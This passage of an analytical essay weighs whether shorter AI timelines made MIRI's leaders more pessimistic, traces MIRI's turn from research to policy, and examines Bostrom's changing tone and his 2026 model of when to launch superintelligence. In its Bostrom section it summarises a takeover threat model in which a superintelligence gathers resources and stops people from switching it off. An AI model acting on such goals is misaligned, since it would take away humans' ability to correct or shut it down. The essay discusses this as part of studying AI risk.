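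However, the 10% figure may understate how much timelines mattered to Soares. He wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect". His numbers agree with this, since of the 23% chance he gave to avoiding catastrophe by 2070, 15 points come from the AI not being possible by then and only about eight from humanity surviving it. Those 15 points could simply reflect the 2070 cutoff, because AI that arrives in 2080 could still kill everyone. But when Carlsmith asked about AGI arriving after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

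This reply is the strongest evidence that shorter timelines made a MIRI leader more pessimistic. If Soares had once expected AGI in the 2070s or later, expecting it sooner could have raised his total risk estimate substantially, but he has published no such early forecast. The 2014 newspaper report gave his chance of sufficient safeguards as 5%, which roughly matches the 95% chance of serious alignment difficulty he gave in 2021. The two questions are worded differently, but if they measure roughly the same belief, he held it about as strongly before MIRI shortened its timelines as afterwards.

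### Thirty to fifty years of hard work

In *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get…*, a short 2023 statement, Yudkowsky wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough to solve alignment, and that people would first have to make themselves more intelligent. He blamed existing institutions, particularly academic bureaucracy, for being unable to tell real alignment work from bogus work.

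This is the most telling evidence about Yudkowsky because it bears almost directly on whether shorter timelines caused his pessimism. If he had become pessimistic mainly because he had lost two or three decades of preparation, getting those decades back should have restored much of his hope. By 2023, he thought it wouldn't. He explained that if universities and funders reward the wrong research, another thirty years will produce much more of it, and nobody in charge will know which parts to trust.

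The words "no longer" also imply that he had once thought 30 to 50 years might be enough. The shortening of his timelines could therefore have contributed substantially to his pessimism if it happened before he changed his mind about this, but not if it happened afterwards. The statement does not say when he changed his mind. In the September 2021 chat, he already doubted that progress at the existing rate would be enough for AGI at any date, which suggests that he had changed his mind, at least in part, by then.

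The statement is short and gives no probability. Someone who says civilization "would not" solve a problem might think failure is 70% likely or 99% likely. Yudkowsky also said only that *this* civilization would fail, and he left open a solution that would take time. In an interview the same year, he hoped for some form of human intelligence enhancement but doubted that genetically engineered people would be ready soon enough. If AGI were fifty years away, such people could be born, grow up and work on alignment. So he could still have preferred a long timeline to a short one, even though he no longer expected ordinary researchers to make good use of the extra time.

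Soares's 2021 comments seem to conflict with Yudkowsky's statement. Soares thought the odds would be much better if AGI arrived after 2070, which was then at least 49 years away, close to the top of Yudkowsky's range. Perhaps the two men disagreed, or perhaps Soares was also imagining a civilization that had changed by 2070. In either case, Yudkowsky's statement can't be taken as the view of everyone at MIRI.

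### Baker and Barnett on what caused the worry

LessWrong users Garrett Baker and Matthew Barnett discussed whether a 19th-century book had anticipated modern fears of AI. Barnett, who is sceptical about AI risk, thought this idea was in tension with the claim that today's fears rest on a technical understanding of deep learning. Baker disagreed, arguing that most people are worried mainly because AGI seems to be arriving so quickly.

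Baker starts from the premise that, before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky already thought early AGI would be very dangerous. To support this, Baker searched Arbital, a website with many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment, and found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function", a mathematical description of what an agent wants. Most of those articles date from the mid-2010s, so they could hardly have discussed the systems that alarmed people later, but they show that Yudkowsky had a case for the danger that did not depend on those systems.

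Baker's next premise is that deep learning made early AGI more likely. This is hard to dispute, since MIRI itself cited AlphaGo when it shortened its timelines. He concludes that a person's total risk estimate could rise sharply just because they extrapolated benchmark scores, without learning anything new about how dangerous AI was.

The conclusion also depends on a premise that Baker doesn't state, that early AGI is much more dangerous than late AGI. Soares accepted a similar premise in 2021. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted it at one time and later mostly given it up.

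Barnett objects to roughly this part of Baker's argument. He argues that it was always reasonable to expect AGI eventually, so nobody should become more afraid merely because time is passing. That is correct if AGI arrives when forecast, but too strong if the forecast date moves closer, leaving fewer years to prepare.

He then infers that people who blame short timelines for their high risk estimates probably mean that AGI is coming *by a riskier method*, deep learning. He distinguishes what first made people worry from what later made them think catastrophe was likely, and thinks deep learning explains the latter. MIRI's wording supports this view, because MIRI warns about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

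Forecasters can raise their risk estimates because they change their minds about how AGI will be built, even if their timelines stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI carries a 50% risk if people build it from parts they understand and a 90% risk if they train it as a neural network. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that people will use neural networks estimates the total risk at 58%. If she becomes 95% sure that they will, her estimate rises to 88%, even if she still expects AGI in the same year.

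People changed their views on when AI would arrive and how it would be built at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing of their statements which change contributed more to their pessimism. Comparing them with people who changed only one view would help, but few such people left a record. Omohundro came close to providing a comparison when he hoped for a switch to more readable AI, and Yudkowsky replied that such a switch would not be enough.

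Barnett's inference also leaves out other possible causes. In 2023, Yudkowsky dismissed 30 to 50 years of work on the grounds that institutions could not recognise good research, not that AGI was near or that it would be a neural network.

### Whether deep learning changed Yudkowsky's case

If Barnett is right, Yudkowsky should have explained how deep learning made the danger greater. Critics complain that he never properly did. In her Asterisk review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier noted that the AI he described in 2008 was hand-coded. She also noted that he was very sceptical of neural networks for years, and has since admitted that this scepticism was a mistake. The book is largely about neural networks, yet she thought it reached exactly the same conclusions he had reached before. She also thought deep learning might weaken his case, because today's most capable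 systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking.

A forum user who quoted Collier went further and claimed, apparently wrongly, that Yudkowsky had expected AGI to come from symbolic AI (programs built from explicit rules) until about 2015. Another user pointed out that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the old symbolic approach would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. The first user later admitted misremembering parts of an exchange with Yudkowsky. Collier's narrower complaint, that Yudkowsky's conclusions stayed the same when the technology changed, does not depend on the claim about symbolic AI.

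Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he could not speak for Yudkowsky, answered that the choice between deep learning and other methods had never been central. As he understands it, Yudkowsky always thought that any system powerful enough to end all wars or greatly extend human life would be extremely hard to make safe, even if its builders understood every part. Deep learning makes this worse because developers grow such systems instead of designing them. Sabien compared the argument to predicting that a strong chess program will beat a person. That prediction can be reliable even if nobody can guess the moves, or if some guesses about the middle of the game are wrong.

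He responded to Collier's point about human writing by referring to the book's supplementary material. Yudkowsky's 2022 list contains one answer, which is that words reveal only the surface of human thought, so a system trained to produce them may work in a completely alien way underneath.

Sabien's reply is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's consistency, but it makes the rise in his risk estimate harder to explain, because a belief Yudkowsky held throughout can't account for a change. Only Sabien's point that deep learning made things worse can explain the rise, and Sabien did not say how much worse. Deep learning could have raised Yudkowsky's estimate a lot if it was around 50% in the early 2010s, but only by a few percentage points if he was already close to certain that AGI would be fatal if anyone built it.

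### A claim without a date

The main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on when superintelligence is built. The book argues that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't choose what the systems will end up wanting. Few of the goals that a very capable system might have would leave room for human beings. A superintelligence with any other goal could defeat humanity, and nobody would get a second attempt. The argument would apply equally to a superintelligence built in 2090, if people still used the same methods and understood it as poorly as they do now.

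Dates still matter indirectly, because people in 2090 might build AI with other methods or understand their methods better. Someone could accept the whole argument but give a fairly low total risk estimate because they expect superintelligence to arrive very late and probably not resemble today's AI. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years has much less reason to expect a new method. The argument itself is not evidence for either date.

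One of Sabien's critics objected that an AI could be unsafe without killing everyone. It might make a deal with humanity, or have no goals and remain a tool that people can direct. Sabien disagreed, warning that people rely too heavily on what they can imagine. This dispute is about how an AI would behave once it existed, and they could have had the same dispute whether they expected superintelligence next year or in a century.

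## Judging what MIRI's move into policy says about its risk estimate

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on research, and now spends most of its effort trying to persuade governments to stop the race to superintelligence. This change does not by itself show that its leaders became more afraid. An organisation picks a plan by comparing how well each option might work, and a new plan can look better than the old one whether the overall danger has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

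Suppose humanity can avoid catastrophe in only two ways: researchers solve alignment, or governments stop AI development. The table uses invented chances for each and treats them as independent.

| Situation | Chance that research succeeds | Chance that governments stop AI | More promising plan | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 2% | Research | 88% |
| Research fails | 1% | 2% | Policy | 97% |
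| Governments start listening | 10% | 14% | Policy | 77% |
| Both | 1% | 11% | Policy | 88% |

In each of the last three rows, the organisation moves from research to policy. Its risk estimate rises by nine points when research fails, falls by eleven when governments start listening, and stays at 88% when both happen. Someone who saw only the move could not tell whether the estimate had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The organisation might even move without changing any of these chances, if it decided that plenty of other groups were doing research and few were talking to governments.

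### What Muehlhauser predicted in 2013

In his 2013 exchange with the systems engineer who expected AGI in about 2025, Muehlhauser described what MIRI would have done if it had held that view for the past year and a half. He supposed that it would have dropped long-term investments such as the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and its own studies of AI forecasting. It would have made the most persuasive case it could that AI was very near to every wealthy person it knew. It would then have used the money it raised to hire the best mathematicians willing to work on Friendly AI, and done almost nothing except in-house research. He added that Yudkowsky and others might have different ideas.

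Muehlhauser wrote this before MIRI's timelines shortened, so he could not have based it on what MIRI later did. He expected short timelines to lead to *more* alignment research, with outreach as a way to fund it.

That is roughly what happened in 2017. After shortening its timelines, MIRI made a new, more engineering-heavy research programme its main focus. In MIRI's account of the programme, Soares listed new low-level foundations for optimisation among its themes and described who might want to work on it. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also lists major funding that year from cryptocurrency donations and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It isn't clear that a warning about near AI attracted this money, since MIRI has usually received more from cryptocurrency donors when that market is booming.

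In 2023 MIRI did nearly the opposite. The median researcher in its staff poll expected AGI in nine years, compared with about thirteen in Muehlhauser's scenario, yet MIRI gave research a lower priority and took its case to governments and the public. Short timelines alone do not explain this. Muehlhauser could assume that concentrated in-house research was the best use of the time left. By 2023 MIRI had tried something close to that and admitted that the effort had largely failed. The difference between his prediction and what MIRI did therefore suggests that it had lost confidence in research, which raises conditional risk. However, Muehlhauser was guessing what his colleagues would do, and he had left eight years before the move.

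Leaving research and entering policy were also separate decisions. In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI says it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began turning to communications and governance in 2023. Its annual spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" in April 2022, after MIRI had given up on one plan and before it had settled on another. His outlook may have depended partly on whether he could see a way out, but the date of one essay is weak evidence for that.

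### The January 2024 strategy update

Bourgon lists three objectives, in order of priority, in MIRI's January 2024 update. The first is to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless people. The second is communications, mainly to support the policy work. The third is research, which includes studies that help with policy and some technical alignment work. If governments are not willing to halt AI yet, Bourgon wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later.

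MIRI was losing hope in technical solutions, but it also had new reasons for hope in governments and the public. Until recently it had put much more hope in alignment, because an international halt looked so hard to agree on and enforce. Then Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs became the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their p(doom).

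Bourgon writes that MIRI already had short timelines, but that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some staff even more pessimistic. Even so, he thought the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier, which he credited to the change in public conversation.

This is the clearest case in MIRI's record of the overall outlook improving while timelines shortened. Some staff expected AGI sooner and the institute had less faith in research, both of which should raise a risk estimate, but the outlook improved slightly. Under the strong form of the timeline-driven account, it should have got worse.

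MIRI's overall risk estimate could have fallen even if shorter timelines made AI look more dangerous, provided MIRI also came to think governments were more likely to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI had given governments a 1% chance of stopping AI and put the risk at 95% if they did not. Its overall estimate would have been 94%. If shorter timelines then raised the 95% to 97%, and a better public response raised the 1% to 5%, the overall estimate would have fallen to 92%.

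The improvement was probably small, because Bourgon also calls policy work "very unlikely to save us". Hope in policy had started low. In *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong user recalls that Yudkowsky was still very pessimistic about it in early 2023. Bourgon was also writing for a group, so the people whose timelines shortened after GPT-4 may not be those who became more hopeful.

### Different plans from similar estimates

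Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, dissented in a footnote to the update. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's greater strength in the longer run was research. She wanted more staff for experimental work, and preferred giving technical evidence to regulators, government science advisers and AI companies over making philosophical arguments to the public. She thought one priority for the next year or two was to work out how regulators could base safety standards on measurements. She expected more from influencing companies and building consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

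Thiergart gave no risk estimate. Her disagreement with Bourgon was about what MIRI was good at and how soon governments would act, so she could have thought catastrophe just as likely as he did. Her interest in the medium to long term is weak evidence that her timelines were longer than his, because even someone who expects AGI in nine years has several years to plan for.

Readers who commented on the update disagreed in similar ways. One thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches. This reader compared the field to physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. Ten years is close to MIRI's own median estimate of the time until AGI, so a person could accept MIRI's timeline and still reject its move away from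 research.

Another reader supported a pause despite having a lower estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. This reader saw about a 50% chance of doom from failed alignment, and about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value even if alignment succeeded, and thought these figures more than enough to justify a pause. We can therefore infer from someone's support for a halt only that their risk estimate is above some fairly low level. The same reader recalled arguing with MIRI in 2011, when it seemed overconfident that it could quickly build and align an AI, and suspected that it was now overconfident about how hard alignment is. This is a critic's memory, but it describes MIRI changing its mind about the difficulty of alignment rather than about when advanced AI would arrive.

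Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason to want a halt. According to another footnote in the update, Soares shares Yudkowsky's view that people should become more intelligent before they attempt alignment. That plan would require a halt whether AGI were due in 2030 or 2050, so their support for a halt does not show how soon they expect AGI.

A reader commenting on MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked why MIRI would not want to fund research on the problems that a pause is meant to leave time for. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky could have added that the use they have in mind for a pause would take far more than a few extra years.

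### What changed after January 2024

MIRI's plan became more ambitious over the next two years. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI said it wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and nothing less would keep misaligned AI from destroying humanity. According to MIRI's recap of 2024, the communications team had two people at the start of that year. By December 2025 it had about seven, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The governance team moved from asking whether governments could monitor computing power to drafting a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

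MIRI's wording about risk shows no such trend. In his written statement for the Senate forum in late 2023, Bourgon called human extinction the "most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. By the end of 2024, MIRI thought an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research. In May 2026, MIRI again called catastrophe the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods. It is simpler to suppose that different people wrote these phrases for different readers than that MIRI's fear grew for a year and then shrank.

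| Date | Document | What happened to the plan | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Bourgon's Senate statement | Outreach already under way | Extinction "most likely" if AI comes before alignment |
| January 2024 | Strategy update | Policy becomes the first objective | "A little less bleak" than a year before |
| May 2024 | Communications strategy | Aim becomes a worldwide shutdown | Misaligned smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone |
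| End of 2024 | End-of-year update | New teams grow | Catastrophe "extremely likely" without government action |
| August 2025 | *The Problem*, reposted | No change | "Upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response |
| December 2025 | Fundraiser | More staff and detailed legislative proposals | Lethal by default, but not hopeless |
| May 2026 | Blog post | Call for an international ban | Catastrophe "most likely" with present methods |
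| June 2026 | Report on donations | Reserves roughly triple | No estimate |

Only one of these documents contains a number. In *The Problem*, which MIRI reposted to a forum the month before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, it wrote that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Because that estimate assumes no such response, their estimate of total risk could be lower. If they also gave such a response a 30% chance of happening and working (an invented figure), and put the risk otherwise at 95%, their total would be about 67%. The published figure is therefore equally compatible with Yudkowsky's near certainty in 2022 and with a large fall since then.

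Other phrases depend partly on how much danger a person will tolerate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, calls the likelihood of human extinction on the default path "unacceptably high", but a person could say that about a 5% chance.

Timeline wording varies a little more. In a September 2024 briefing, MIRI (2024) said it would be surprised if superintelligence were still "several decades away". MIRI's undated *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says twenty years instead. The difference could reflect new evidence or just more precise wording. Both briefings warn of extinction, and the undated one also calls the timeline "highly uncertain".

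MIRI seems to have stayed hopeful about policy. Stewart, a member of its communications team, wrote in a 2024 newsletter that MIRI had become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about an agreement between governments. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) found its conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, and said that some members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. It also warned that world leaders were still a long way from a coordinated response.

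The political opportunity grew in 2026. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that staff at the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September, according to Fortune (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI put beating their rivals ahead of safety. MIRI cited Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown as signs that a global conversation about AI had begun.

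If better politics made MIRI slightly more hopeful in 2023, these events might have done so again. Its usual wording would not show this, because MIRI mostly writes about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Its total risk estimate, which also depends on whether anybody builds it, could have fallen by several percentage points since 2024 without any change in its public warning.

MIRI's funding is no better a guide to its risk estimate, because an organisation with more money does more whatever it thinks the odds are. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, on top of $3.4 million from the fundraiser. MIRI said the donations would let it hire and carry out ambitious plans with more confidence.

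### Whether MIRI has reasons to shade its estimates

Critics can fairly object that MIRI now campaigns for a policy and asks for money to do so, which gives it reasons to choose its words carefully. A campaigner has reason to make the danger sound great, but also to sound hopeful, since few people donate to a cause that its organisers call lost. MIRI's fundraising appeal describes the default outcome as lethal and the situation as not hopeless. MIRI might have written that whether its total risk estimate was 60% or 98%.

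MIRI says its public statements reflect its beliefs. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wrote in the May 2024 strategy that several people had urged her to be more diplomatic. She refused because many other groups already took the pragmatic approach, and because she thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them and that only the full message could win the drastic measures MIRI wanted. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI as a result. By her account, many people at more cautious organisations agree with MIRI in private but say something milder in public.

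Duleba wrote this after MIRI had changed its strategy, and her third reason is a claim about what persuades people. MIRI's statements from before 2023 are better evidence of its candour, because it had less to gain then from alarming the public. In 2020 it told its supporters that its main research programme had largely failed, and in 2022 its founder wrote that humanity would not survive. An organisation that chose its estimates to please donors would hardly have said either. MIRI's bleakest statements came before its policy campaign, so the campaign can't have caused them.

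MIRI can be candid and still choose which of its beliefs to emphasise. A MIRI employee who replied to comments on the January 2024 update explained that policymakers can check for themselves that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. They would find it much harder to check that a solution is probably generations away, so MIRI does not rest its whole case on that belief. In 2026 it started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says its staff hope these subjects will make readers more willing to consider the long-term risks. In 2018 MIRI also adopted a policy of keeping much of its research private by default, but that policy concerned technical results that might help someone build dangerous AI, not opinions about the level of risk.

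Hiring can also change an institution's stated views without anyone changing their mind. For its first communications roles, MIRI looked for good writers who used only valid arguments and already shared its perspective. Meanwhile, it was doing much less alignment research, the work most likely to attract people who thought alignment had a chance. A poll of the staff today might therefore be more pessimistic than one from 2021, even if nobody who answered both had changed their estimate.

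## Judging whether Bostrom's change of tone was a change in his risk estimate

MIRI's leaders have sounded much the same about superintelligence since 2023, but Bostrom now sounds much more hopeful than he once did. In 2014 he wrote the best-known warning about it, in 2024 he wrote a book on how good life with it could be, and in 2026 he wrote a paper that makes a case for building it fairly soon. Over the same period he came to expect it earlier. If his risk estimate fell while his timeline shortened, he would be a clear exception to the timeline-driven account. But he may have kept roughly the same estimate and begun writing about a different question.

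### Few numbers for AI alone

Bostrom's earliest well-known figure covers all threats to humanity's future, including nuclear war, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he judged that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no deadline and did not say how much of the 25% came from AI.

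In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom reported that people who had studied the subject typically put the total risk for this century at 10% to 20%. This is lower than 25%, but it does not show that he had become more hopeful, because the estimates were other people's and covered only one century. He also wrote that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

The same paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe without anyone dying early, for example if it could never again make progress. This helps explain why Bostrom later worried about a permanent ban on AI.

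In *Superintelligence*, which is about AI alone, Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. The first such system might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. It could have almost any goal, because intelligence alone does not make a system care about people. Whatever its goal, it would probably have reasons to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. In his example, an AI tasked with making paper clips destroys humanity because people are in the way.

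Bostrom attached no probability to this argument. "Default" means what would happen if people took no special precautions, and much of the book is about what those precautions might be. A reader could accept the argument and put the total risk at 10% or 90%, depending on how likely they thought people were to find good precautions and use them.

The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observed that Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions. The nearest thing to a numerical estimate of AI risk from him in this period is secondhand. In a forum discussion about his later work, one user recalled a lecture on *Superintelligence* in which he put the risk of doom at less than 50%. Another user thought his estimate in 2014 had been less than 20%. Both could be right, but "less than 50%" is too broad to show most changes in his estimate.

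According to Al-Sibai, Bostrom told Business Insider in 2019 that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. This comparison ranks the two dangers but gives no probability for either. Someone who thought climate change had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity could agree with him while putting the risk from AI at only 1%.

### From warning to utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. He then asks what would give life meaning once nobody needed human labour. Because the book assumes this good outcome, he could have written it whether he thought humanity had a 5% or a 95% chance of reaching it.

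In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Levy asked Bostrom what had changed since the earlier book. Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that his excitement about the benefits was consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong. He did not say that he now saw less danger. According to a listener's summary of a 2024 interview with the podcaster Liv Boeree, Bostrom said that he had always written about both sides, but that drawing attention to the pitfalls had seemed more urgent in the past because people who avoided them would have plenty of time to think about the rest.

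His older work supports this. His story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* is an allegory of ageing and death in which a dragon eats thousands of people every day. His 2003 essay warned about superintelligence but concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it, with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could protect them from other dangerous technologies. So more than twenty years before his 2026 paper, he already both feared superintelligence and favoured building it soon.

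His fear that people might become too cautious does seem newer. According to a forum user's summary of a 2023 interview, Bostrom said that the world was still paying slightly too little attention to the risks, but he worried that it might go too far the other way and never build AGI, which he would consider tragic. Another user found it very surprising that he took the possibility of a permanent worldwide ban seriously. According to The Decoder, Bostrom sees strong economic, medical and military reasons for developing AI that would make a ban hard to maintain.

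If governments banned AI forever, the chance that AI would wipe out humanity would fall almost to zero. But on Bostrom's definition, the ban might itself be an existential catastrophe, because it could permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of what it otherwise might. Fear of such a ban could therefore make him more worried about existential risk as a whole without raising his p(doom) from AI.

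### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while everyone alive today will die fairly soon if nothing changes. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will kill them within months. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

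Bostrom's comparison depends on his person-affecting view, which here means that he considers only how the outcome would affect people who already exist. If superintelligence killed everyone, the calculation would count the remaining years of life that eight billion people would lose, but not the generations who would never be born. He leaves an analysis that includes those generations to future work.

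He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People who launch it have some chance of dying at once and some chance of a very long life. On average, they live longer by launching if

> risk of catastrophe < 1 − (life expectancy without superintelligence ÷ life expectancy with it)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For life after a successful launch, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year, without ageing, would live about 1,400 more years on average. The threshold is therefore 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400), or about 97%.

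A smaller medical benefit would lower the threshold a lot. If a successful superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as life today. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections.

The 97% figure comes entirely from comparing two lifespans, so it would be the same whether Bostrom thought the risk was 1% or 90%. News reports have made this easy to miss. Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026) said that, by the paper's logic, building superintelligence would be mathematically justifiable even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. This describes the arithmetic fairly but omits the option of waiting, which takes up most of the paper.

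### How long to wait

If safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous each year, people might live longer on average by waiting. But in Bostrom's model about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait, and they lose their chance of a longer life. The best time to launch comes when another year of research would no longer make up for those deaths. In his notation, the best wait in years is

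> t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching now and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates are *m₀* before a launch (1 in 40) and *m₁* after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. With his death rates, the formula gives these waits:

| Risk of launching now | Research removes 1% of the risk each year | Research removes 5% | Research removes 50% |
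|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 4.8 years |

The waits are longest when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. Waiting is less attractive when research is very slow, because people gain so little from it, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary.

Anyone following this model would also accept a great deal of risk. If research removes 5% of the danger each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 32%, whether it started at 50% or 95%.

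Bostrom then adds factors that change the best launch date. If people care less about the distant future, centuries of extra life are worth less to them, so they should usually wait longer. If life after the launch would be much better than life today, they should launch sooner, and impatience can then be a reason to hurry. He also allows for people valuing each additional year less than the one before, pointing out that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. This makes them more cautious and lengthens the best wait.

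Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before developers can build AGI from any pause between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a working system. So he imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress at the start of that pause, then about a year of fast progress, before progress slows. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

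It can even be worth speeding up development to reach this productive period sooner. In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly until they can build AGI, and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it.

That advice depends on developers stopping at the right moment. Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, where someone who reaches too early or too late misses or gets hurt. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to choose when to stop.

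Only some of Bostrom's doubts about pausing earlier concern values. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, companies might move to less careful countries, or cheaper computers might accumulate until somebody could make a sudden, dangerous leap. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Someone who believes these things might oppose an early pause even if they cared only about preventing extinction.

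### Opposite advice from the same estimate

Suppose two people agree that superintelligence would carry a 20% risk if somebody launched it today, and that research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. One uses Bostrom's basic model and wants to launch now. The other cares only about whether humanity survives. She thinks that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure), and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. She would therefore launch in about 46 years, when the risk from AI has fallen below 2%.

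They agree about how dangerous AI is, how fast research is going and how likely the other dangers are. But they differ by almost half a century on how long humanity should wait, because he counts the people who will die in the meantime and she counts only the survival of the species.

Bostrom has written from both points of view. Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's 2013 paper argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Bostrom reached that figure by counting the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In the 2026 paper, he cites his earlier work showing that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be best as long as it makes extinction less likely.

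Bostrom could therefore have come to view speed more favourably by 2026 without lowering his risk estimate. He could have considered superintelligence equally dangerous in 2013 and 2026, and still recommended centuries of caution in the earlier paper and a launch within a few years in the later one.

### Objections to the paper

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, once wrote that *Superintelligence* might prove the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*. The 2026 paper shocked him. He thinks Bostrom makes a bold case for speed but, by limiting himself to one ethical view, leaves himself room to deny that he recommends it. Häggström argues that Bostrom is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, since somebody might build a misaligned superintelligence before the other appears.

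Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree might go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If Bostrom answered that people who refused had misunderstood their own interests, Häggström would call that paternalism.

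Commenters on LessWrong raised similar complaints, and Bostrom answered several of them. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that it was the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated ethical view, or one of several theories given weight in a "moral parliament". He conceded that people might quote the paper carelessly. On consent, he said a patient can make the final decision about an operation and still want somebody to work out the odds.

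One persistent critic thought the view too implausible to be worth studying in this way. The critic argued that it implied every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

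The critic's distinction greatly affects the result. Another commenter rebuilt the basic model and assumed a fairly modest concern for future generations, with people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this assumption moves the best launch date from about nine years away to about 22, and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

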